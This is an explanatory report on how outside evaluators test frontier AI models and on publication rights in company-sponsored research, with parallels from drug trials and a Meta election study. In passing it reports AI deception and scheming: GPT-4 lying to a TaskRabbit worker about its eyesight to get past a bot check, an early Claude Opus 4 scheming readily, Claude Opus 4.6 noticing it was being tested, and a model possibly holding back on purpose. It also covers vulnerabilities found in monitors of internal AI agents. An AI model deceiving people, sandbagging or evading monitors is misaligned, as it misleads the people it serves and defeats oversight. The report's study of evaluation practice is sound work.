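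The UK's AI Security Institute later published its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which found a step up over earlier models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected system. In May, the institute reported that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts and had also completed a second simulation that the first version had failed, according to Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

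Other findings seemed to weaken Anthropic's claims. The security company AISLE reported that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and the technology site The Decoder ran the headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that many news outlets had "uncritically parroted" the company, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AISLE had given its models detailed hints, including which parts of the code to examine. Finding a flaw without those hints is harder.

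The fullest outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), appeared on 11 June, nine weeks after the announcement. It combined about fifteen sets of tests and concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting known flaws, by about seven months of normal progress (with a plausible range of three to thirteen). Its conclusion about finding new flaws was less certain. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic's free credits had also paid for a lot of extra searching. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

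Epoch AI also found that some sceptics had been misled by test results for an early version of Mythos Preview. That version was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the one partners received was much stronger. Later testing supported one of Anthropic's two main claims and left the other uncertain. By then, many people were already talking about the next model, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released two days before the review.

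Anthropic's figures also became more informative over time. On 22 May it published a progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated serious in free, publicly available software. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had examined 1,752 of them. Of these, about 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic projected from these rates that nearly 3,900 of the flaws would prove serious, which is sound only if the examined cases resemble the rest.

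Volunteers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 26,153 claimed findings of all kinds, of which 202 were fixed. The low number of fixes is stronger evidence of a shortage of people to make repairs than of false findings, but it also means that Anthropic could safely publish details of very few flaws.

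### The government as gatekeeper

In early June, Anthropic was still choosing who got access, and it expanded Project Glasswing beyond its first 50 or so partners (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Then, days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it presented as a safer version of Mythos, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic took both offline.

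On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 customers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Reporters therefore did not know whom to call for a second opinion on Sol, as they could have called Cisco or the Linux Foundation about Mythos Preview in April.

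The government's reasons were as hard to check as Anthropic's original claims. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon and found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that officials were deciding who got new models without any law, process or oversight.

Anthropic said on 30 June that the government had lifted its restrictions on both models. In mid-July, CNBC reported that the administration would have to approve the partners in future early releases, partly through a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. The version republished by ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), attributes this to people familiar with the matter. A White House official denied it, saying that cooperation was voluntary and that companies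 decided the timing and scope of their releases. Constantin (2026) noted the same contradiction in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The June restrictions make the denial hard to accept in full, but they do not prove that officials approve every partner.

If CNBC's sources are right, anyone who wants early access needs approval from both the company and the government, and either could exclude a critic. The government is in some ways easier to challenge than the company, because it is subject to freedom-of-information laws and a tester excluded for past criticism could try the constitutional arguments that The New York Times used against the Pentagon. But officials could withhold many of the relevant records on national security grounds, and a court case might well last longer than the early-access period.

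In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access, which security professionals can apply for. A journalist who wanted to check Anthropic's claims about a model would not obviously qualify for any of them.

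## Publication rights in company-sponsored research

An embargo ends at a set time, but a researcher who tests a product under contract with its maker may need the company's permission to publish at all. For decades, drug companies have paid outside researchers to test their drugs. Regulators and ethics committees hold copies of some of the paperwork from these trials, so other researchers have been able to measure how much the published record differs from what the trials found.

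### What researchers sign

Every clinical trial has a protocol, a plan that sets out its methods in advance and often states who owns the data. *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) compared 44 protocols for company-initiated trials in Denmark from 1994 and 1995 with the papers that followed. In 22 trials, the company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 protocols set other limits on publication. None of the papers mentioned any of these limits.

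*Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009) reports that the researchers used Danish protocols because they could not get British ones, and that a drug industry body accused them of scientific misconduct over the study. Later studies found a similar pattern. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda et al., 2016) examined 647 protocols from 2000 to 2003, of which 456 mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of those agreements, the company could read papers before publication, and some also let it block them. Only about a quarter of the resulting papers mentioned such agreements.

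In *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) found limits on investigators' access to data or rights to publish in 29 of 32 Danish trials from 2012 and 2013 that were fully sponsored by companies. None of the patient consent documents mentioned these limits. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the protocols, so they could publish totals but not detailed examples.

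These figures include mild limits as well as severe ones. Among all 42 trials in the 2021 study, including ten that companies had only partly sponsored, the company could read drafts in 30, delay publication in 21, and require the researchers to follow its comments in 13. Only the last of these powers gives the company editorial control. A company may have a good reason to read a draft, such as catching an error or applying for a patent before a rival can. In the 1990s, the University of California gave sponsors 30 days to comment, and 60 more if they were applying for a patent.

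Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed American medical schools in 2004. Of the 107 that took part, about 85% said they would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether the results are published. The schools disagreed about less obvious kinds of control. Half said they would let the sponsor draft the manuscript, and 24% said they would let it insert its own statistical analyses.

A school's stated policy can also differ from what its contracts guarantee. In an earlier survey by a team at Duke University, the median school reported that only 1% of its contracts for trials at several sites gave authors independent access to all the data, according to Duke Health. An author who can see data from only one hospital can sign a paper in good faith without being able to check its main conclusion.

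### A thyroid study that appeared six years late

In 1987, the maker of Synthroid, the dominant brand of a common thyroid medicine, asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to compare it with three competing versions. The company had reason to expect a good result, because Dong had recently published a letter that listed Synthroid among the preferred brands. But the study, which ended in 1990, found that all four versions were equivalent (Rennie 1997, *Thyroid Storm*).

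Dong had signed a contract that barred publication without the company's written consent. UCSF's rules forbade such clauses, but nobody at the university had screened the contract. The company, by then Boots Pharmaceuticals, spent four years attacking the study's methods, although two university investigations found only trivial faults. A university lawyer told Dong that the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, and the medical journal JAMA scheduled the paper for 25 January 1995. Then a new lawyer warned that UCSF would not defend the researchers if Boots sued, and Dong withdrew the paper 12 days before publication.

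Boots was negotiating the sale of its drug business, which BASF bought that March for $1.4 billion. A few months later, company employees published the UCSF data in a journal that one of them helped edit. They gave Dong's team no credit and concluded that the versions were not therapeutically equivalent.

The public learned of the dispute from The Wall Street Journal in April 1996. Under pressure from the FDA, the company, by then called Knoll, agreed that November to stop blocking the paper, which JAMA published in April 1997. Dong's team had estimated that switching to the other versions could save $356 million a year. Knoll apologised for the delay but still argued that the study was flawed. Rennie, a JAMA editor, found it hard to believe that the company would have gone to such lengths if Synthroid had done better.

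Reporters found this story without the company's help, but only because a researcher had fought for years to publish and left a trail of letters. They would have found much less if the researcher had given up after the first complaint. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997) also describes a survey of 2,167 researchers from the same issue of JAMA. Nearly 20% had delayed a paper by six months or more, for reasons that included patent applications, legal disputes and slowing the spread of unwelcome results. None reported interference as serious as what Dong faced.

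### How the regulator's files showed what was missing

Research on antidepressants did not have to rely on surveys, because the FDA keeps a record that companies cannot edit afterwards.

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA the trials it intends to use as evidence. It must state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data, and name the primary outcome, the one measure that decides whether the trial succeeded. Afterwards, it must report the results using those methods and submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians check. The agency therefore knows about each trial before anyone knows the result, and judges for itself whether the drug worked.

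Turner, Matthews et al. (2008) collected the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants for *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. Colleagues had obtained some of these reviews through freedom-of-information requests. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The team searched for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the drug companies when it could not find one.

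| What happened to the trial | FDA verdict: positive | FDA verdict: negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|
| A journal article agreed with the FDA | 37 | 3 |
| A journal article presented the trial as positive | – | 11 |
| No journal article | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 38 | 36 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared successful. The FDA judged that 38 of the 74 trials (51%) had succeeded.

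Missing trials explain only part of this gap. If the journals had reported the 11 recast trials accurately, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have looked successful. The rest of the gap comes from the articles on those 11 trials, which all highlighted a favourable result as if it were the primary outcome. Nine left out the real primary outcome, and two gave it less prominence. Readers could not have detected this from the articles alone, because few of them identified the primary outcome.

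Readers could find an accurate account of 97% of the successful trials but only 8% of the others. Here the adverse finding in the selection formula is a trial that did not clearly succeed, and the ratio of the two rates is about 0.09. Nobody has this kind of number for AI labs.

Turner and colleagues could not tell who was responsible for the trials going unpublished. Companies may have withheld the results, researchers may not have written them up, or journals may have rejected them as uninteresting. A guaranteed right to publish would fix only the first of these problems. The unpublished trials were nearly as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients against 153, so small size alone does not explain why they were not published.

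The drugs had some benefit even in the FDA's data, but the journals exaggerated it. On a standard scale of how much better patients did on a drug than on a placebo, the average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. The exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% across the 12 drugs.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeats the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 of the successful trials and seven of the 15 unsuccessful ones. That is 47% of the unsuccessful trials, compared with 11% for the older drugs (the update counts the older trials slightly differently). Of the other eight, six were never published, and two appeared only in a combined article that emphasised a positive result.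 Journal articles exaggerated the average effect by 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

Thirty trials is a small sample, and five of the six unpublished ones tested the same drug, vilazodone. Between the two periods, journals and US law began to require companies to register trials publicly. The 2022 study suggests that these requirements played a major part in the improvement, but says that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it anyway.

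The FDA's files also have gaps. Both studies started from drugs that the agency had approved, so they could not include trials of drugs that companies gave up on. They also left out trials that began after a drug went on sale, and measured how well drugs worked, not how safe they were.

### What reached newspaper readers

News stories can leave out information from even accurate journal articles. *Coverage by the News Media of the Benefits and Risks of Medications* (Moynihan, Bero and colleagues, 2000) analysed 207 American newspaper and television stories from 1994 to 1998 about aspirin for preventing heart disease, the cholesterol drug pravastatin, and alendronate, which treats thinning bones.

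Of the 124 stories that put a number on the benefit, 103 gave only the relative change. In May 1996, three television networks reported that alendronate could halve the incidence of hip fractures, and one reporter called the results "almost miraculous". In the trial, the rate had fallen from 2% to 1%. Both ways of stating the result are true, but a patient deciding whether to take a drug for years would probably react differently to them. Only 47% of the stories mentioned possible harms, and 30% mentioned the cost.

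Of the 170 stories that cited an expert or a study, 85 cited at least one with a financial tie to the drug's maker, and only 39% of those 85 disclosed the tie. All but one of the 85 were about the two newer drugs, which were still under patent. The other was about aspirin, which had long been off patent.

The reporters did not need special access to learn about these ties, because Moynihan and colleagues counted only ties already disclosed in the scientific literature. A reporter could have found them in a library or asked about them. This supports the view that expertise and news habits matter as well as access. But a reporter could not have checked as easily whether the company had other, unpublished trials, since reading the journals more carefully would not have revealed them.

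### Facebook, Instagram and the 2020 election

Drug researchers can give patients a pill without the manufacturer's involvement, but social media researchers need Meta's cooperation to change what a large random sample of Facebook or Instagram users sees. In 2020, Meta agreed to make such changes with a group of academics to study how its platforms affected that year's US presidential election.

The Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* describes a group of 17 academics who agreed with Meta from the start that they would publish whatever they found. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University assembled the group. The academics had the final say over the design, analysis and wording of the studies. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from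 the company for themselves, and they hired their own press team. An outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, could attend meetings, read drafts and emails, and publish his own verdict.

These terms were much better than those in most of the drug contracts. Meta could refuse a request that threatened users' privacy or would have breached its legal obligations, but it could not veto a paper over embarrassing findings. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) emphasises the academics' "full operational and intellectual independence".

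The first four papers appeared in Science and Nature in July 2023. In some of the experiments, volunteers saw their feeds in date order instead of the order chosen by the platform's algorithm, or saw no reshared posts. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), an announcement by Tucker's research centre, CSMaP, reports that algorithms strongly influenced what people saw but that changing them did not sway political attitudes. A later paper, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, found that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarization, knowledge or turnout.

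Wagner, who had watched more than 500 hours of meetings, judged the work rigorous and trustworthy in a commentary in *Science*, but he called it "independence by permission" and advised against using the project as a model. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he explained how Meta could influence the research even though it did not control the conclusions.

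Meta decided which experiments were possible. Some academics wanted to design and test new features that might reduce polarization, but Meta allowed only simpler changes, such as reordering posts or paying people to leave the platforms for a while. The academics also never held users' raw data. In other partnerships, researchers have got such data by becoming temporary employees, which this group had refused to do. Refusing kept them financially independent but made them rely more on Meta for evidence. They could check code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen.

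The academics also had to know what to ask for. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta declined. After Science accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data. When an academic objected that Meta had said no, the researcher replied that another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

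The order of publication mattered too. Meta's researchers suggested finishing the experiments first, and had told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* quotes him suggesting that Meta may have wanted the most attention to go to a finding that its platforms needed little new regulation. He also offered an innocent explanation, that experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several kinds of data, and leading journals like them. The academics agreed to the order, so the first headlines were about small effects.

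The academics and Meta then disagreed in public about what the papers meant. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that they added to evidence that key features of its platforms did not "alone" cause harmful polarization or meaningfully change political attitudes. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* calls this aggressive spin and a "straw man", since few critics claim that social media is the only cause. Wagner and Science also thought Clegg had gone too far. Meta had wanted to publish the statement before the papers came out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected. The agreement protected the academics' text, but Meta could still summarise their work for a much larger audience.

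A second dispute, in 2024, concerned the experiment that compared date-ordered feeds with Facebook's normal algorithm between late September and late December 2020. The experiment found that people with the normal feed saw less content from untrustworthy sources. In a letter to Science, Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made dozens of temporary changes to the algorithm around the election to limit false claims about voter fraud. Using separate data, they estimated that views of untrustworthy news sources fell by about a quarter. Readers might therefore credit the everyday algorithm with an effect that came partly from emergency measures.

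The researchers stood by their results and noted that they had warned in the paper that a study at another time might have different results. Science did not withdraw the paper, but published an editorial on the missing context. In Meta's defence, it had publicly announced some emergency measures in 2020, and limiting lies about an election is a good reason to change a feed. But the company could change what the academics were measuring during the study, and their right to publish did not prevent that. Bagchi and colleagues could detect the effect because they had data from outside the experiment.

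### What carries over to AI, and what is missing

The drug contracts suggest that restrictions on publication are common wherever companies commission tests, and that readers seldom hear about them. Some AI evaluators already disclose more than drug researchers did in the 1990s. METR disclosed Anthropic's cuts to its assessment, while none of the papers from the 44 Danish trials mentioned the limits in their protocols. Outsiders rarely see evaluators' contracts, so they usually cannot tell whether other evaluators have accepted limits without disclosing them.

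The recast antidepressant trials suggest that published tests can also mislead. Unless a lab has said in advance which test it will rely on, it can emphasize the most favorable result without writing anything false. Labs have begun to publish some thresholds in advance, which makes this harder. But with a threshold such as "significant help to a novice" who wants to build a weapon, the lab still decides which test to use and what score meets the threshold.

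AI labs can also change what outsiders are testing, as Meta did. A drug company cannot alter a pill halfway through a trial without invalidating the trial, but an AI lab may update a model several times during an evaluation, and should if testers find something dangerous. A report may then be accurate about the earlier version but misleading about the one people use.

The size of the distortion in antidepressant research is not a reliable estimate of its size in AI research. A drug company almost always wants its drug to beat the placebo, so outsiders can predict which results it would rather not publish. An AI lab's preferences are less clear, because evidence that a model is dangerous may also impress customers. Outsiders can also check a released model far more quickly than they can repeat a drug trial, which takes years and hundreds of patients. Selective publication should therefore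 be easier to detect in AI when the public can use the model.

Above all, AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files. No public body receives a complete list of a lab's planned tests, with the method and standard for success for each, before the results come in, and then reaches its own verdict on each test. If a system card describes 20 tests, nobody outside the lab can tell whether it ran 20 or 200. The Danish researchers had another source because an ethics committee had to approve each trial before it began, but tests of AI models usually need no such approval.

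Copying the drug system would not be simple. A trial is a distinct event with named investigators and a start date, while a lab can run thousands of automated tests on dozens of unfinished versions of a model. A register of every run would be too long to be readable, so someone would have to choose which tests to include. The obvious choice is tests that inform a decision to release a model or use it inside the company, but a lab could then avoid registering an awkward test by calling it exploratory.

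A register would also have to work much faster than medicine's did. Prozac, the first of the 12 antidepressants, won approval in December 1987, and Turner and colleagues published their comparison in January 2008. The correction was still useful after 20 years because doctors were still prescribing the drugs. Customers may replace an AI model within months, and after that a complete record of its tests would mainly help people judge how far to trust the lab's next report.

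## The terms on which outsiders test frontier models

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files, so what the public learns from an outside test of an unreleased model depends mostly on a private agreement between the lab and the tester. System cards and testers' reports disclose enough of the terms to show how these agreements work.

### Who tests, who pays, and for how long

A lab chooses its outside testers and may choose to have none. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include the largest labs, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm their own tests, add independent methods or bring in expertise. In September 2026, Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute. Such refusals normally leave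 no public record, and most readers could have learned of this one only from the press. METR staff were working inside Anthropic at the time, so the refusal doesn't show that the company expected a bad result.

Outside testing also needs funding. Anthropic did not pay METR for its autumn assessment of the company but gave it free tokens, the units in which labs measure and charge for a model's use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Governments pay for their own institutes, and donors support most of the nonprofits. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the donors' money unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the labs pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would start. A tester paid from such a fund could annoy one lab without losing its income.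 But the Forum's members are the labs, so the industry would still control the money unless someone else ran the fund.

The agreement also settles which version of the model the tester gets. In early 2023, OpenAI let METR, then a part of the Alignment Research Center called ARC Evals, test GPT-4 before its release. According to OpenAI's system card, the testers had no access to the final version, which could handle longer texts, and could not fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. They found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources, but they had tested a weaker model than the one customers got.

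An early version of a model can also look worse than the one released. In 2025, Apollo Research found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against releasing it, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in its system card and said it had largely fixed the problem before release.

The time testers get matters as much as the version they test. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers days for work that had taken months with GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Later that year, Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

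A tester who runs out of time can publish a weak result or none. In January 2026, Apollo received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release. The model's output so often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test that Apollo thought the results would reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere. Checking this would have taken many more experiments, so Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic reported this in its system card. Given the model's remarks, this disclosure was more informative than a report that the tests had found no problems.

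### How deep the tester can look

Testers may see a model's answers, the reasoning it writes before answering, its internal workings, or the lab's documents about it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* groups these kinds of access into three levels.

| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the lab tells the tester | When it might be enough |
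|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the reasoning | Very little | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | A substantial amount | A release with a large jump in ability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect all the internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release decision that rests on the tests |

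The EU's code of practice asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. The paper suggests that the three levels match the three standards the code mentions, which are best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

A tester with black-box access can prove that a danger exists but can seldom rule it out. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind. A tester with time for 300 requests has only about a 26% chance of seeing it happen, compared with 95% for 3,000 requests. A tester who can read the model's probabilities may be able to estimate how likely the harmful answer is without waiting for it to appear.

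Refusals cause testers more trouble than rarity. If a model declines 500 requests for help with a weapon, the tester still doesn't know whether it could have helped. That matters because someone might later find a wording that gets past the refusals, or steal the model and train them away. A lab can deal with much of this without giving access to the model's internals, by lending the tester a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse. Reading the model's reasoning also helps, because it may show that the model is holding back on purpose. The tester can go further by fine-tuning the model to try as hard as it can at the dangerous task and then measuring how well it does.

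With shallow access, testers therefore mostly err by missing dangers. Shallow access can also cause false alarms, for example when a tester has no time to repeat a surprising result, and the paper expects deeper access to reduce both kinds of error. But false alarms are more likely to be caught, because testers have a reason to recheck an alarming result and usually don't look again when they find nothing.

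Shallow access distorts the public record more than a refusal does. In the earlier worked example of selection, the lab opened 120 troubling matters and 480 reassuring ones to outsiders, and about 15% of the published findings were adverse. Suppose that outsiders with shallow access notice only half of the troubling matters. After clearance, 42 adverse findings reach the public. The 60 unnoticed problems add 60 mistaken reassuring reports, even though everyone involved is honest, and the adverse share falls to about 7%.

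Outsiders with complete access to a model still can't see most of what happens around it. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR asks labs for evidence on three subjects. The first is the lab's internal incidents, and whether its training might be hiding signs of something worse. The second is whether AI agents working inside the company could do serious harm undetected. The third is how much AI is speeding up the lab's own research.

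### Who may change the report

Testers themselves have reasons to leave things out. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, ISED, advises them to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test for future use. The British institute, UK AISI, has published notes from a discussion in which evaluators did not settle what to share. The harder issue is what the lab may take out. Many of METR's reports include a note on independence that gives the terms, so readers can follow how they have changed.

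| Date | METR's work | The lab's power over what METR published |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Informal pilot tests of GPT-4 | METR worked under an NDA and had no right to disclose |
| August 2025 | Tests of GPT-5 before release | OpenAI reviewed and approved the report |
| October 2025 | Review of OpenAI's safety testing of gpt-oss | OpenAI reviewed and approved the text |
| November 2025 | Tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI reviewed and approved the report |
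| May 2026 | *Frontier Risk Report*, on four labs' internal models | The labs cleared non-public facts but had no editorial control |
| November 2026 | Assessment of research speed at Anthropic | Anthropic could remove non-public facts, and METR could disclose that it had |

In the GPT-4 pilot, the model told a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit that it had poor eyesight, to get the worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots. This became one of the best-known stories about AI risk, and the public heard about it because OpenAI put it in the system card. OpenAI could have kept a less interesting failure private, and the testers would have had no right to mention it.

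By August 2025, METR could publish its own report on GPT-5, but METR said that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required approval, a condition it had not accepted for any other report on its website. In return, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's reasoning and answered an "assurance checklist" of facts about the model's training that METR's conclusions depended on and that no outsider could have found by testing.

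Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later wrote in an online comment that METR had removed from the public version details and wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report it had sent OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. That is reassuring, but other researchers still can't read the removed extracts to judge those conclusions for themselves.

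A right of approval covers the whole text, including the parts that contain no secrets. METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both found catastrophic risk from the models unlikely, so OpenAI was approving favorable findings. Nobody outside the two organizations knows how OpenAI would have handled an alarming draft, or whether METR wrote more cautiously because it knew OpenAI would review the text.

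Outsiders can review a company's safety tests without testing the model themselves, as METR and others did for OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI planned to let anyone download the model, so it fine-tuned it for biological and hacking tasks to see how dangerous a criminal could make it. It showed the reviewers a draft of its methods, gave them some non-public details, and held a one-hour question session. According to OpenAI, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent. Companies rarely publish such counts, which let readers see that the company turned some advice down.

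METR reviews Anthropic differently. Anthropic writes a risk report, and METR judges its argument. In the first review, a pilot on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work, METR (2025) saw the full and redacted drafts, obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation, and commented on the redactions. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. METR also conceded that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review, so the arrangement could find weak reasoning in an honest report but would be much less effective against a dishonest one.

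METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted copy when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and judged that the company had presented its evidence clearly on the whole. Another Anthropic report argued that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was low for that model and weaker ones, but METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published its original review beside an updated one, with an appendix setting out the differences, so readers could see what METR had thought before the company responded. For the update, METR had also seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the answers to more than two dozen questions.

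Some of METR's other work inside the companies has uncovered flaws. METR reports that in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has done similar work at OpenAI. A lab can use such findings to fix vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them. A finding that its whole argument for safety is weak is less useful to the lab, so the May review is better evidence of METR's independence.

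### A verdict without most of the evidence

METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic used about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Under a policy it posted that October, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

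These terms are much better than the ones METR had in 2023, but they leave a problem that disclosure can't solve. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Brinsa notes that only "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared its central estimate of the speed-up, so even people who had seen everything did not fully agree. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and called that judgement substantially uncertain. A reader who suspects that the true share is 50% has little evidence with which to argue the point.

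Cotra (2026) made a more general version of this complaint in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, weeks before the assessment appeared. An accountant can certify a company's books because there are settled rules for what the books should contain. Cotra, an AI researcher, argues that AI risk can't yet be "audited" in this sense, because labs do not make standardised claims that someone could verify and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Publishing the evidence would let other researchers debate it, which might lead to settled methods.

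That argument is strongest for the kind of question METR was studying. It is weaker for a test with a clear outcome, such as whether a tester broke into a monitoring system, because a trustworthy verdict may be all that most readers need and publishing the method could help an attacker.

### What other testers can say

Apollo's findings have often reached the public through the lab's own system card, as its advice on Claude Opus 4 did. The lab therefore chooses what to quote, although Apollo also publishes its own research. Apollo's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI improved on this by ruling out cuts made only because a finding was embarrassing.

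In a 2024 statement of its approach, the UK institute said it would publish selected results but withhold commercial secrets and material that could harm national security. It also said it would not certify any model as safe. Its first published results, that May, covered five models and identified them only by colours. Readers could learn that some leading models were easy to trick into giving harmful answers, but not which ones. By the time it tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the institute was naming the model and publishing its scores.

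Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has moved the other way. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Trump administration officials told the center to pause public reports of its model reviews while the government carried out an executive order on AI. Under such a pause, the public would not see bad results even if the lab were willing to have them published.

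### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that evaluators embedded at Anthropic could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said its assessors should have "editorial independence". Both companies then had to turn these statements into contract terms.

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI arm, Faculty, a British company it had agreed to buy that January, would do the work. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic would pay for the evaluation, though it said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, neither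 of which was available.

Anthropic deserves some credit for saying this before its critics did. Accenture, with revenue of about $70 billion a year, could also survive losing Anthropic's fees more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing its only big client. But it sells consulting work based on Claude, and an evaluation that frightened companies away from Claude would hurt that business too. In October, Anthropic listed independence among its criteria for evaluators, saying they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's position is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the rule against dependence.

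The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside testers, also joined the dispute with an open letter. Its AEF-1 standard already set minimum conditions for independent testing, including enough technical access to carry out the intended assessment and a published policy on the tester's conflicts of interest.

On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both labs had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its main sources, two unnamed people familiar with the talks, said the labs feared that evaluators working in their offices might carry secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the two sides were discussing whether lab employees should watch the evaluators work, and whether to bar evaluators from being embedded at two labs at once.

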